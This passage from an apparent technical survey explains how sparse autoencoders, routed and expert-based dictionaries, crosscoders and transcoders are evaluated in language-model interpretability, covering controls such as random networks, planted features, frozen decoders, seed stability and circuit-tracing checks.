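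Shi and colleagues also describe a soft version of RouteSAE, which reads a weighted average $\sum_i p_i x_i$ of all layers. If eight layers had perpendicular activations of equal length, equal probabilities would cut the squared length of the average to 1/8 of a single layer's. If the activations were identical, the length would not change. Real layers should be closer to the identical case, because each one adds an update to the same residual stream. The incentive is therefore probably much weaker in the soft version.

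### Differences in length between layers

The loss also contains $\|x_{i^*}\|^2$, the squared length of the chosen activation, which differs between layers. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* finds that activations in deeper layers are longer, so errors on them dominate the loss when a single autoencoder covers several layers. In a hypothetical case where activations have length 10 at layer 4 and length 30 at layer 11, the same relative error adds nine times as much to the loss at layer 11. A RouteSAE trained on such activations could therefore reduce its loss by choosing shallower layers, regardless of what the deep layers contain.

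Shi and colleagues guarded against this by normalising the activations, following *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). They subtract the average of an activation's entries from each entry, then scale the result to length 1, before the autoencoder reads it and before computing any errors. Activations from every layer then have the same length, so the loss simplifies to $r\, p_{i^*}^2$.

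Normalising therefore removes the advantage of short activations but leaves the reward for flat probabilities. This depends on the order of the steps. If the tool normalised after multiplying by $p_{i^*}$, the probability would cancel:

$$\frac{p_{i^*} x_{i^*}}{\|p_{i^*} x_{i^*}\|} = \frac{x_{i^*}}{\|x_{i^*}\|}.$$

The router could then affect the loss only by switching from one layer to another, so it could not learn. Shi and colleagues write that they normalise the language model's activations, which suggests that normalisation comes first.

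Some layers can be easier to reconstruct than others even when their activations have equal length. Suppose that a vector shared by every token accounts for 90% of the squared length at one layer and 50% at another. The constant $b$ can supply much of this shared part, which leaves less for the latents to reconstruct at the 90% layer. Relative error can therefore differ between layers for reasons that have little to do with the concepts they represent.

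The usual evaluation would not show how flat the probabilities had become. Gao and colleagues normalise the squared error by dividing it by the error of always predicting the average activation. If $p_{i^*}$ is about the same on every token, it shrinks both errors by the same factor and cancels out. RouteSAE's normalised error of about 0.18, slightly worse than the TopK SAE's 0.15, doesn't measure how sure the router was. Shi and colleagues also warn against comparing the two figures because the tools reconstruct different inputs.

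Some of the published examples are evidence against completely flat probabilities. They include latents with activations between 15 and 29. The dictionary's directions have length 1, so an input of length 1 could hardly produce such values, and the inputs must have been longer than Gao and colleagues' method would make them. One common variant divides by the standard deviation of the entries, which would give Llama's 2,048-entry activations a length of about 45. Multiplying by a winning probability of 1/8 would shorten them to about 5.7, too short for an activation of 29, whereas multiplying by 0.9 would leave about 41. If these examples come from scaled inputs, the router was fairly sure of its choice at least on those tokens, but if Shi and colleagues computed them from unscaled activations, they aren't evidence about the router either way. The average winning probability would settle the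 question and be easy to report.

### How good RouteSAE's latents are

RouteSAE could be a good tool even if its layer weights are a poor guide to Llama. With 64 active latents, Shi and colleagues found 22.5% more interpretable latents than with ordinary sparse autoencoders, and a 22.3% higher interpretation score. They counted only latents whose activation exceeded 15 in at least four contexts, which left more than 4,000 for RouteSAE and more than 3,000 for the TopK SAE. For the score, GPT-4o rated 100 randomly chosen latents from each tool on a scale from 1 to 5. RouteSAE stayed above 4.4, while the TopK SAE fell from just over 4.0 to about 3.7 as the number of active latents increased.

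This comparison changed two things at once. The TopK SAE read only layer 11, whereas RouteSAE read several layers and learned which one to use. Reading shallow layers might alone be enough to raise the scores, since latents for single words are easy to rate as consistent. One RouteSAE latent, for instance, responds to forms of "flourish" and "thrive".

Testing a RouteSAE with a frozen random router would separate the effect of having access to several layers from the effect of learning which one to use. If the random router scored as well as the learned one, RouteSAE's advantage would come from access to several layers. Even if the learned router did better, that would be weak evidence that its weights show where concepts peak. A router can give the dictionary more uniform inputs by sending similar tokens to the same layer, even if that layer isn't the best one for them.

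The measurements are also rough. A fixed threshold depends on the scale of the activations, and Shi and colleagues concede that a threshold of 15 may be unfair to the crosscoder they tested, which had only about 200 interpretable latents. Multiplying by $p_{i^*}$ shrinks RouteSAE's inputs, so the threshold, if anything, works against RouteSAE. For the ratings, GPT-4o had to label each latent word-level, long-range or unclear, with examples from the 2021 study, so the prompt already contained the division into low-level and high-level latents. GPT-4o described one latent as responding without exception to words such as "each", "neither" and "both", but the three contexts printed below that description show it responding to "next", "on" and "onto".

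### Using the model's own router

If the model under study is a mixture of experts, a tool can use the model's router instead of training its own. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, did this with NR-SAE on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google. They worked on the fifteenth of its thirty layers, where a router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts. NR-SAE has a dictionary of 512 latents for each expert. When the router picks an expert, that expert's dictionary becomes available, and up to four of its latents can be active. For each token, 4,096 of the tool's 65,536 latents are therefore available, and at most 32 are active.

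There are two versions. The autoencoder reads an expert's output $y$ and reconstructs it, while the transcoder reads the input that all the experts share and predicts what each chosen expert will output. Both minimise

$$\frac{\sum \|g\,(y - \hat{y})\|^2}{\sum \|g\,(y - \bar{y})\|^2},$$

where $g$ is the weight that Gemma's router gives to the expert, $\bar{y}$ is the average output and the sums run over tokens and chosen experts. The explained variance is 1 minus this ratio. The weight $g$ multiplies the error much as $p_{i^*}$ does in RouteSAE, but Gemma's router is frozen, so training the tool cannot lower the loss by changing $g$.

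Knowing which dictionary was used here also tells us which expert Gemma ran, and Gemma would have run that expert even if nobody had trained a dictionary. Whether an expert's identity is useful for organising latents has yet to be tested.

Bistras and Johnson compared NR-SAE with three controls that use the same loss and the same number of latents per token. In two of them, the dictionary depends on an expert's rank. One dictionary is used for the expert the router scored highest on the token, another for the second highest, and so on down to the eighth.

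- The wide rank control has eight dictionaries of 8,192 latents each. It stores as many latents as NR-SAE and has as many parameters, but it searches all 65,536 latents at every token. If NR-SAE did well only because of its total size, this control should match it.
- The narrow rank control has eight dictionaries of 512 latents. It searches 4,096 latents per token, as NR-SAE does, but stores only 4,096 in total. It tests whether searching a short list is enough.
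- The shuffled control has exactly the same design as NR-SAE, but a new random permutation for every sequence of text decides which dictionary serves which expert. Eight different dictionaries still open at each token, but none of them belongs to an expert for longer than one sequence.

The explained variances after ten million tokens, averaged over three random seeds, were as follows:

| Tool | Latents stored | Latents searched per token | Autoencoder | Transcoder |
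|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide rank | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Narrow rank | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

NR-SAE's worst seed beat the best seed of every control, in both versions and at all three points in training that Bistras and Johnson measured. Neither the number of stored latents nor the length of the search explains the lead. The smallest margin was 0.038, over the wide rank autoencoder, with a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.040. With three seeds, that interval mostly reflects variation between texts.

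The wide control may not have finished learning. As a transcoder, it did worse than the narrow control despite having sixteen times as many latents, but that gap shrank from about 0.041 after two million tokens to 0.024 after ten million. The gap between the wide control and NR-SAE did not shrink in that time. However, ten million tokens is a tenth of what Shi and colleagues used, and all the tools shared one learning-rate schedule. Bistras and Johnson limit their claim to early training at this one layer.

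The large margins over the shuffled control are the easiest to overread, because its transcoder has an impossible task. All eight open dictionaries receive the same input, and the permutation changes with every sequence, so the input doesn't indicate which expert each dictionary should predict. The rank controls' dictionaries could in principle learn this, since the input determines which expert comes first. The score of 0.118 therefore measures how a tool performs without that information, not how well an arbitrary but stable division would do.

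The shuffled control resembles the router that Fan and colleagues redrew at every training step, which did much worse than their frozen random router. A closer test of Gemma's division would use a frozen random router to assign expert outputs to the 128 dictionaries. Each dictionary would then train on a stable part of the data unrelated to expert identity.

Even a stable random division would lack one advantage that NR-SAE gets from Gemma's architecture. An expert computes its output as $y = W_i h$, where $h$ has 704 entries and $y$ has 2,816, so all its outputs lie in a space of at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the total. A dictionary that serves one expert has to cover only that space, rather than one such space for each of many experts. Bistras and Johnson point this out but have not measured how much of the margin it explains. A Gemma with random parameters would give NR-SAE the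 same kind of advantage, so running all four tools on one would show how much of the lead depends on what Gemma has learned.

Another missing test would use a learned router over the same 128 dictionaries, as in the Switch SAE. If it did as well as the model's own router, the model's router would still have the advantage of already existing, but expert identity would not be a better way to divide the latents. Bistras and Johnson also suggest a baseline that needs no training: keep the four neurons that contribute most to each expert's output. This would show whether the trained dictionaries improve on what is already visible inside the experts, although the comparison would be inexact because the baseline chooses among 704 neurons and can use negative values.

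Two details of the procedure could favour NR-SAE. Bistras and Johnson consulted the evaluation text while developing the tool's activation rule, though they never trained on it. They also reused the NR-SAE runs from an earlier experiment whose results they knew, and trained only the controls for this one. The paper lists both as limitations, and a rerun on new text would remove them.

NR-SAE may well have duplicated latents, since its dictionaries cannot share any, but Bistras and Johnson did not count them. A duplicate would mean something different here than in the Switch SAE. If the dictionaries for experts 5 and 90 contain the same direction, both experts probably write along it, which would be worth knowing about Gemma. But no one has tested whether any of the latents has a meaning that a human could recognise, or how replacing the experts' outputs with the reconstructions affects Gemma's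 predictions. Explained variance measures neither, and sparse dictionaries can score well on it for reasons that have little to do with what a model has learned.

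## Testing what a sparse dictionary has found

An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions and adds up the active ones. The classic loss adds a penalty on activity to the squared reconstruction error. Newer designs such as TopK replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. These designs all reward accurate reconstruction from few latents, but they don't require a latent to match a concept the model uses.

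### The usual scores

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores:

- Explained variance measures how accurate the reconstruction is, as in the NR-SAE experiments.
- Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. It runs from 0 (as bad as replacing the activation with zeros) to 1 (no damage).
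- For automated interpretability, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active.
- Sparse probing picks the latent whose activity differs most between, say, positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately that latent alone classifies new ones.
- Causal editing swaps latent values between two words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French.

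An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without revealing any structure in them. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active latent at a time, which could give every possible activation its own latent.

### Dictionaries for random networks

If a score reflects what a model has learned, it should drop when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of four altered versions:

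- the model at step 0, before any training;
- a fully re-randomised model, in which Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaced every parameter matrix;
- a partly re-randomised model, which kept the trained token embeddings;
- a noise control, which kept the trained layers but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it occurred.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen latents. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and had to judge whether the marks matched the latent's activity. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and randomised models than between either and the noise control. But in the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower on interpretability, which fits an earlier finding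 by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers.

Loss recovered can't show whether a sparse dictionary has found the model's patterns or its own, because a random model predicts text so badly that replacing its activations with reconstructions makes no difference. Interpretability scores hardly change even when an SAE is poor. On Pythia 1B, SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active latents reconstructed activations clearly worse than standard SAEs, but their latents scored about as well.

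This is largely because latents that follow a single token are easy to predict. In the step-0 model, one latent responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. In a fully re-randomised model, another responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $q_t$ is the share of its activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

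$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t.$$

A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose towards the later layers in the trained models, but in the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

Entropy alone does not measure abstractness, because a latent that is active on random tokens also has high entropy, and the noise control had high entropy throughout. The trained model differed in having a group of latents with both high entropy and good interpretability scores. These latents respond to many different words for a reason that a description can capture. Even this combination is a rough measure, since a latent for the upper-case and lower-case forms of one word would count as more abstract than a latent for a single form.

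The match between trained and random models does not mean that SAEs invent their latents. A random network gives "trainers" the same vector each time and passes it on through its layers. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has the same sparse $z$ and merely different directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random layers can make activations sparser than their input, though they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

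The "trainers" latent thus correctly describes the random network's activations. In the noise control, where tokens have no consistent vectors, the same kind of SAE produced latents that nobody could describe well. The random network result doesn't undermine a claim that activations carry a certain word, but an average interpretability score that a random network can match is no evidence that the model learned a concept in training.

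These averages also can't show whether a particular latent depends on training. To test this, a researcher could run the same text through the random model and its SAE, and look for a latent that is active on the same tokens. Heap and colleagues' entropy results suggest that SAEs do find something more in trained models, and they don't claim otherwise.

### Recovering planted features

Artificial data make it possible to compare a dictionary with the right answer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated vectors with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions $f_i$:

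$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i c_i f_i.$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. Each vector contains about 20 features. Four SAE designs were given the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, and each true feature was then compared with the most similar latent.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it strictly limits the number of active latents for every vector, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

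In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

These percentages make the results look worse than they are, because the features' frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that misses the rest misses only features that rarely occur. But a rare feature can be the one that matters, for example in a search for signs of deception. Explained variance was the same for TopK as for designs that recovered about a fifth as many features.

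Explained variance is sometimes more informative. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, explained variance ranked the four designs in the same order as feature recovery. The absolute values were still misleading. Matryoshka explained 77% of the variance, but the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.31.

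A more realistic set-up than the one Korznikov and colleagues used would be easier in one respect, although they argue that it would only be harder. Features that are active together interfere less when there are more dimensions for each one. Their vectors have one active feature for every five dimensions, while their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B typically use 160 latents for 2,304 dimensions, or about one for every 14.

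### Freezing part of the dictionary

For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues limited how much parts of the SAE could learn. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so only the latents' thresholds and directions can adapt. A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the usual scores measured what an SAE has learned, these versions should score much lower than a fully trained SAE.

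The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The paper's summary reports 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all of this. The probing score belongs to a frozen decoder and the editing score to the soft-frozen one. The fuller results for BatchTopK are as follows. The second column gives the highest cosine that a latent can reach with a direction at right angles to its starting point:

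| Version | Highest cosine | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, floor 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, floor 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, floor 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
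| Frozen decoder, matched to activations | 0 | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 1.00 | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder with the better probing score did contain some information about the model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so more of them point where activations vary most.

Trained SAEs often do outperform frozen ones. The revised paper compares five frozen versions with trained SAEs across two designs and three layers, giving 30 comparisons per score, each with three random seeds. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on causal editing. If there were no real differences, one or two of the 30 should reach significance by chance. With only three seeds, a nonsignificant difference is also weak evidence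 that two versions are equally good.

Some of the editing results could hardly have distinguished between the versions. The editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so a tool that changes nothing should get about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and probing at chance, but it scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527. All the editing scores for that model and for layer 19 of Gemma were between 0.48 and 0.54.

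At layer 12 of Gemma, the scores are higher and the comparison is more informative. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing there, and it was the only version that no trained SAE significantly outscored on editing at any layer, so it matters how random its directions are.

A floor of 0.8 allows a great deal of learning. If $u$ is the starting direction and $w$ is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, the latent can move to

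$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,w.$$

This keeps a cosine of 0.8 with the start and has a cosine of 0.6 with $w$. In 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost at right angles to any given feature, so nearly every latent could reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any one feature. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature, and the closest of 73,728 random directions would have only about 0.09.

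Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen decoder has practically no chance of containing a given feature exactly, but a latent with a cosine of 0.6 to the feature has still learned a lot about it. Their stricter floors partly answer this objection. The editing score fell only to 0.681 when the highest cosine was 0.31, and to 0.562 when the decoder could not move at all. A small learned component seems to account for much of the editing performance.

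A simpler explanation for the interpretability result is that the score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder decides. The encoder trains freely in both frozen-decoder versions, so it adapts to the fixed decoder, much as the trainable parts of a model adapt to a frozen router. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, while trained SAEs averaged 0.90. Interpretability scores can therefore detect random activation patterns but not wrong directions.

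Sparse probing picks the best latent out of tens of thousands, and in a set that large some will correlate with sentiment or a profession by chance. A trained SAE's probing score therefore means little without a baseline from a frozen dictionary of the same size.

### Retraining from another seed

A latent that depends on the SAE's random initialisation is a poor candidate for a basic unit of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. Two SAEs can hold the same latents in a different order, so they paired latents across SAEs to maximise the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

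Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with the classic penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

*Position* (2025), which urges researchers to make consistency between runs a priority, offers a theoretical argument in favour of TopK. It gives conditions under which any two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries. These include that the SAE reaches the lowest possible error and that different sparse combinations always produce different activations. TopK's near-perfect recovery of equally common planted features fits this theory, but the disagreement on real models suggests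 that the conditions fail there or, as Paulo and Belrose believe, that training stops at one of many imperfect solutions.

A latent can still be meaningful if it doesn't reappear in a second SAE. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a score of 0.865, but the second SAE had no similar latent. Perhaps the dictionary was too small to include every feature, and each run learned a different subset.

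Another possibility is that different runs divide up the same part of the activations differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated this with 96 TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about three quarters of them, a higher rate than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

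Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, although the stable latents were only about two and a half times as active. Descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

Together, however, the unstable latents spanned much the same space in every run. In a space of ten dimensions, for example, one run may find ten axes and another may find a rotated set. The two sets share no axis but span the same space. An unstable latent can therefore point to something real in the activations, even though its exact direction, and any name a researcher gives it, comes from the random seed.

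Agreement between seeds is also limited evidence. SAEs trained on a random network could well agree on a latent for "trainers". SAEs can also agree because they share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, and they suspect that this explains some earlier reports of matching latents in neighbouring layers. If the loss favours a wrong solution, SAEs with different seeds can all learn it.

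### Concepts that seem exclusive to one model

The standard crosscoder has such a loss, because it penalizes the length of each latent's direction in both models. Its false "chat-only" latents result from two errors, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

In a simplified example of complete shrinkage, a concept has strength $a$ in a model, and the crosscoder chooses the length $d$ of that model's direction. Suppose that the latent's activation is 1 and each unit of length costs 1. The crosscoder then minimises

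$$(a - d)^2 + d, \qquad d \ge 0.$$

Setting the derivative, $-2(a-d) + 1$, to zero gives $d = a - 0.5$, or $d = 0$ if $a$ is below 0.5. If the concept has strength 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, the lengths are 0 and 1.5, so the concept looks exclusive to the chat model although both models have it. This can happen without a large relative difference, because the penalty subtracts 0.5 from any strength above 0.5 and reduces the rest to zero. Strengths of 0.4 and 0.8 would become 0 and 0.3.

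The other error, latent decoupling, occurs because splitting a concept into two latents doesn't increase the loss. Suppose both models represent a concept by a direction of length 1, and its activation is 3. A single shared latent has a sparsity penalty of $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent have a combined penalty of $3 \times 1 + 3 \times 1 = 6$ and reconstruct both models equally well. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, even though it is the correct description.

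Splitting a concept into one latent per model can even save a latent. If the concept is sometimes active in both models and sometimes in only one, an accurate dictionary needs three latents: one shared, one for the base model alone and one for the chat model alone. With only the two exclusive latents, the dictionary achieves the same loss and can use the third for something else.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It asks how well a latent's chat direction would explain the base model's activations if a researcher could choose its strength freely:

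$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2.$$

Here $f_j(x_i)$ is the latent's activation on text $x_i$. The solution is

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2},$$

which measures how far the base model's activations point along the latent's direction when the latent is active. Doing the same for the chat model and dividing gives

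$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. If the concept's strength is 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, the ratio is 0.2, so Latent Scaling detects the base model's share, which the crosscoder had set to zero.

The same calculation can locate the missing share. After complete shrinkage, it is in the crosscoder's error, the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. After latent decoupling, other latents have supplied it in the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore compute one ratio from the errors and one from the reconstructions, and accept a latent as chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

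Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents for Gemma 2 2B failed this test. Some of the 3,176 had a cosine similarity of 1 with a base-only latent, as decoupling predicts. Crosscoders from another team showed similar errors. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but when the researchers compared the 3,176 chat-only latents with the same number of the most chat-specific latents from a BatchTopK crosscoder, the BatchTopK set had more genuine cases at every threshold they tried.

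BatchTopK avoids shrinkage because it does not penalize vector length. It also discourages decoupling because it limits the number of active latents, and splitting a concept uses two latents instead of one shared latent.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the labels matter for behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added a set of latents along their chat directions, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. With all latents added, both crosscoders narrowed the gap equally, by 78% in the opening tokens of a response.

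The two crosscoders differed when the researchers ranked the chat-only latents by how much longer their chat direction was than their base direction. With BatchTopK, the top half of the ranking closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, but ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling picked out the important ones. The standard crosscoder had captured the difference between the models about as well as BatchTopK had, but much of that difference was mislabelled because of the loss it was trained with.

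BatchTopK can also favor shared concepts over exclusive ones, because it selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues let each model choose its latents separately, they got more chat-only latents, but no more genuine ones, and decoupling increased. Neither design can distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that fine-tuning made active in new situations.

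### Latents that are active much of the time

Researchers can also be too suspicious of the tool. Some SAE latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, and a few on more than half. These dense latents are hard to interpret and seem to contradict the idea of a sparse dictionary, so some researchers treated them as by-products of training and designed penalties to remove them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether SAE training produces dense latents regardless of its input. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. If training produced dense latents regardless of input, they should have reappeared, but very few did. When the researchers instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal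 number of ordinary latents, the new SAE again had many dense ones. The results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something specific in the activations. The control is not quite strict enough, because dense latents probably account for more of the variance than ordinary ones, and an SAE might assign dense latents to whatever varies most. Removing other directions with the same total variance as the dense latents would test that. Sun and colleagues found that only one pair of latents matched the direction of greatest variance, and that most dense latents were only weakly related to the top five such directions. This makes the explanation less likely.

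The researchers also identified what some of the latents do. In early layers, several track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. In the last layer, 21 dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair affects how certain the model is. Removing the pair's direction changed the spread of the model's predictions far more than removing random latents did. This effect shrank when the researchers froze the step that rescales activations, so the model seems to use the direction through that step. Evidence that the model uses a direction is stronger than evidence from the retraining test, which cannot distinguish what Gemma learned from what its architecture would produce anyway.

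The tool still affects how dense latents look. Most of those active on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents for a quantity that can go either way, such as how early or late a position is. The line along which the two latents lie comes from Gemma, but the SAE divides it into two "features". *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the restriction to non-negative activations among the obstacles to getting the same dictionary from every run.

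Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that others span the right space without matching the directions the model uses. The removal experiment cannot rule out either possibility because it deletes the whole space at once. The experiment also covers only the last layer, where dense latents are unusually common.

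## Checking whether a transcoder computes the way the model does

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the model. To explain how the model gets from there to a later activation, a researcher also has to account for the MLP block in between, which has thousands of nonlinear neurons. Because of this nonlinearity, the effect of a latent before the block on a latent after it depends on the rest of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one input. This one case does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do.

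Their solution was to replace the block with a transcoder, which they trained to minimise

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j(x),$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z_j(x)$ is the activation of latent $j$. Each latent has an encoder vector $u_j$ and a decoder vector $d_j$. At a given token, latent $j$ in an earlier layer contributes

$$z_j(x)\,(d_j \cdot u_k)$$

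directly to latent $k$ in a later layer. The second factor is the same for every input, so it describes a general connection between the two latents.

Transcoders make circuits much easier to read, but they also introduce a new kind of error. An SAE only decomposes an activation, so it cannot misrepresent the steps that produced it. A transcoder computes the block's output itself, and it may reach the same output by different steps, as two sorting algorithms can. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) discusses mechanistic faithfulness, the property of computing an output by the same steps as the original. A transcoder without this property can match the model on ordinary text but diverge from it on unusual inputs.

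Olah also points out that this divergence is limited because transcoders have to match the model after every layer, not just at the end. If one sorting program had to match another's memory after every step, it would probably have to use the same algorithm.

### Circuit tracing and its checks

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a readable substitute for a whole language model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can also write to later layers. If $z^m$ lists the activations of the latents that read the residual stream at layer $m$, the reconstructed output of the MLP block at layer $\ell$ is

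$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{m \le \ell} W^{m \to \ell} z^m.$$

The replacement model uses these reconstructions in place of the MLP blocks and keeps the original attention layers. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence.

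To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a closer copy of the model, called the local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations at their original values, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. These changes guarantee that the copy's output exactly matches the original's, so the match is no evidence that the copy uses the same steps. The researchers draw the copy's active latents and their connections as an attribution graph, and remove the less important parts.

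Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by changing latents in that model. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path, left the other paths mostly intact and changed the answer from 95 to 98.

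If attention is fixed and latent B reads directly from latent A's output, changing A is nearly guaranteed to change B by about the amount the graph predicts. The real test is whether the change then passes from B to a further latent C. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. Some of this correlation must come from direct connections.

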